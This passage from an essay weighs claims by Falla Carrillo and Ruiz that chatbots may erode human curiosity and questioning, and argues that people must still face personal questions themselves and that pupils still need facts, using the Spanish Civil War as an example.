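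Falla Carrillo (2026) warns in *¿Adiós a la ciencia humana?* that human science may lose the impulse that founded it if intellectual work passes to algorithms. This worry does not depend on who asks better questions, and if he means curiosity, it is close to Ruiz's worry about the decline of wonder. A person who never wondered why a lake is blue gets little from a machine's answer.

People also have to face some questions themselves, whoever thought of them first. Suppose a woman has been putting off asking whether she still wants her job. A chatbot might raise the question before she does, word it better, and even predict her answer, but she would still have to decide whether to stay and live with the result. Ruiz's prediction is more plausible if "favour" means that people who can face such questions will live better. His interest in the good life makes that a natural reading, though the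 headline alone doesn't make clear what he meant.

Even on that reading, schools could wrongly decide to teach questioning instead of facts because chatbots can supply the facts. Pupils need facts to ask more specific questions. A pupil who knows nothing about the Spanish Civil War can ask a chatbot what caused it, but will get the same answer as everyone else. Knowing that the military rising of July 1936 failed in Madrid and Barcelona would let that pupil ask why it succeeded in Seville.
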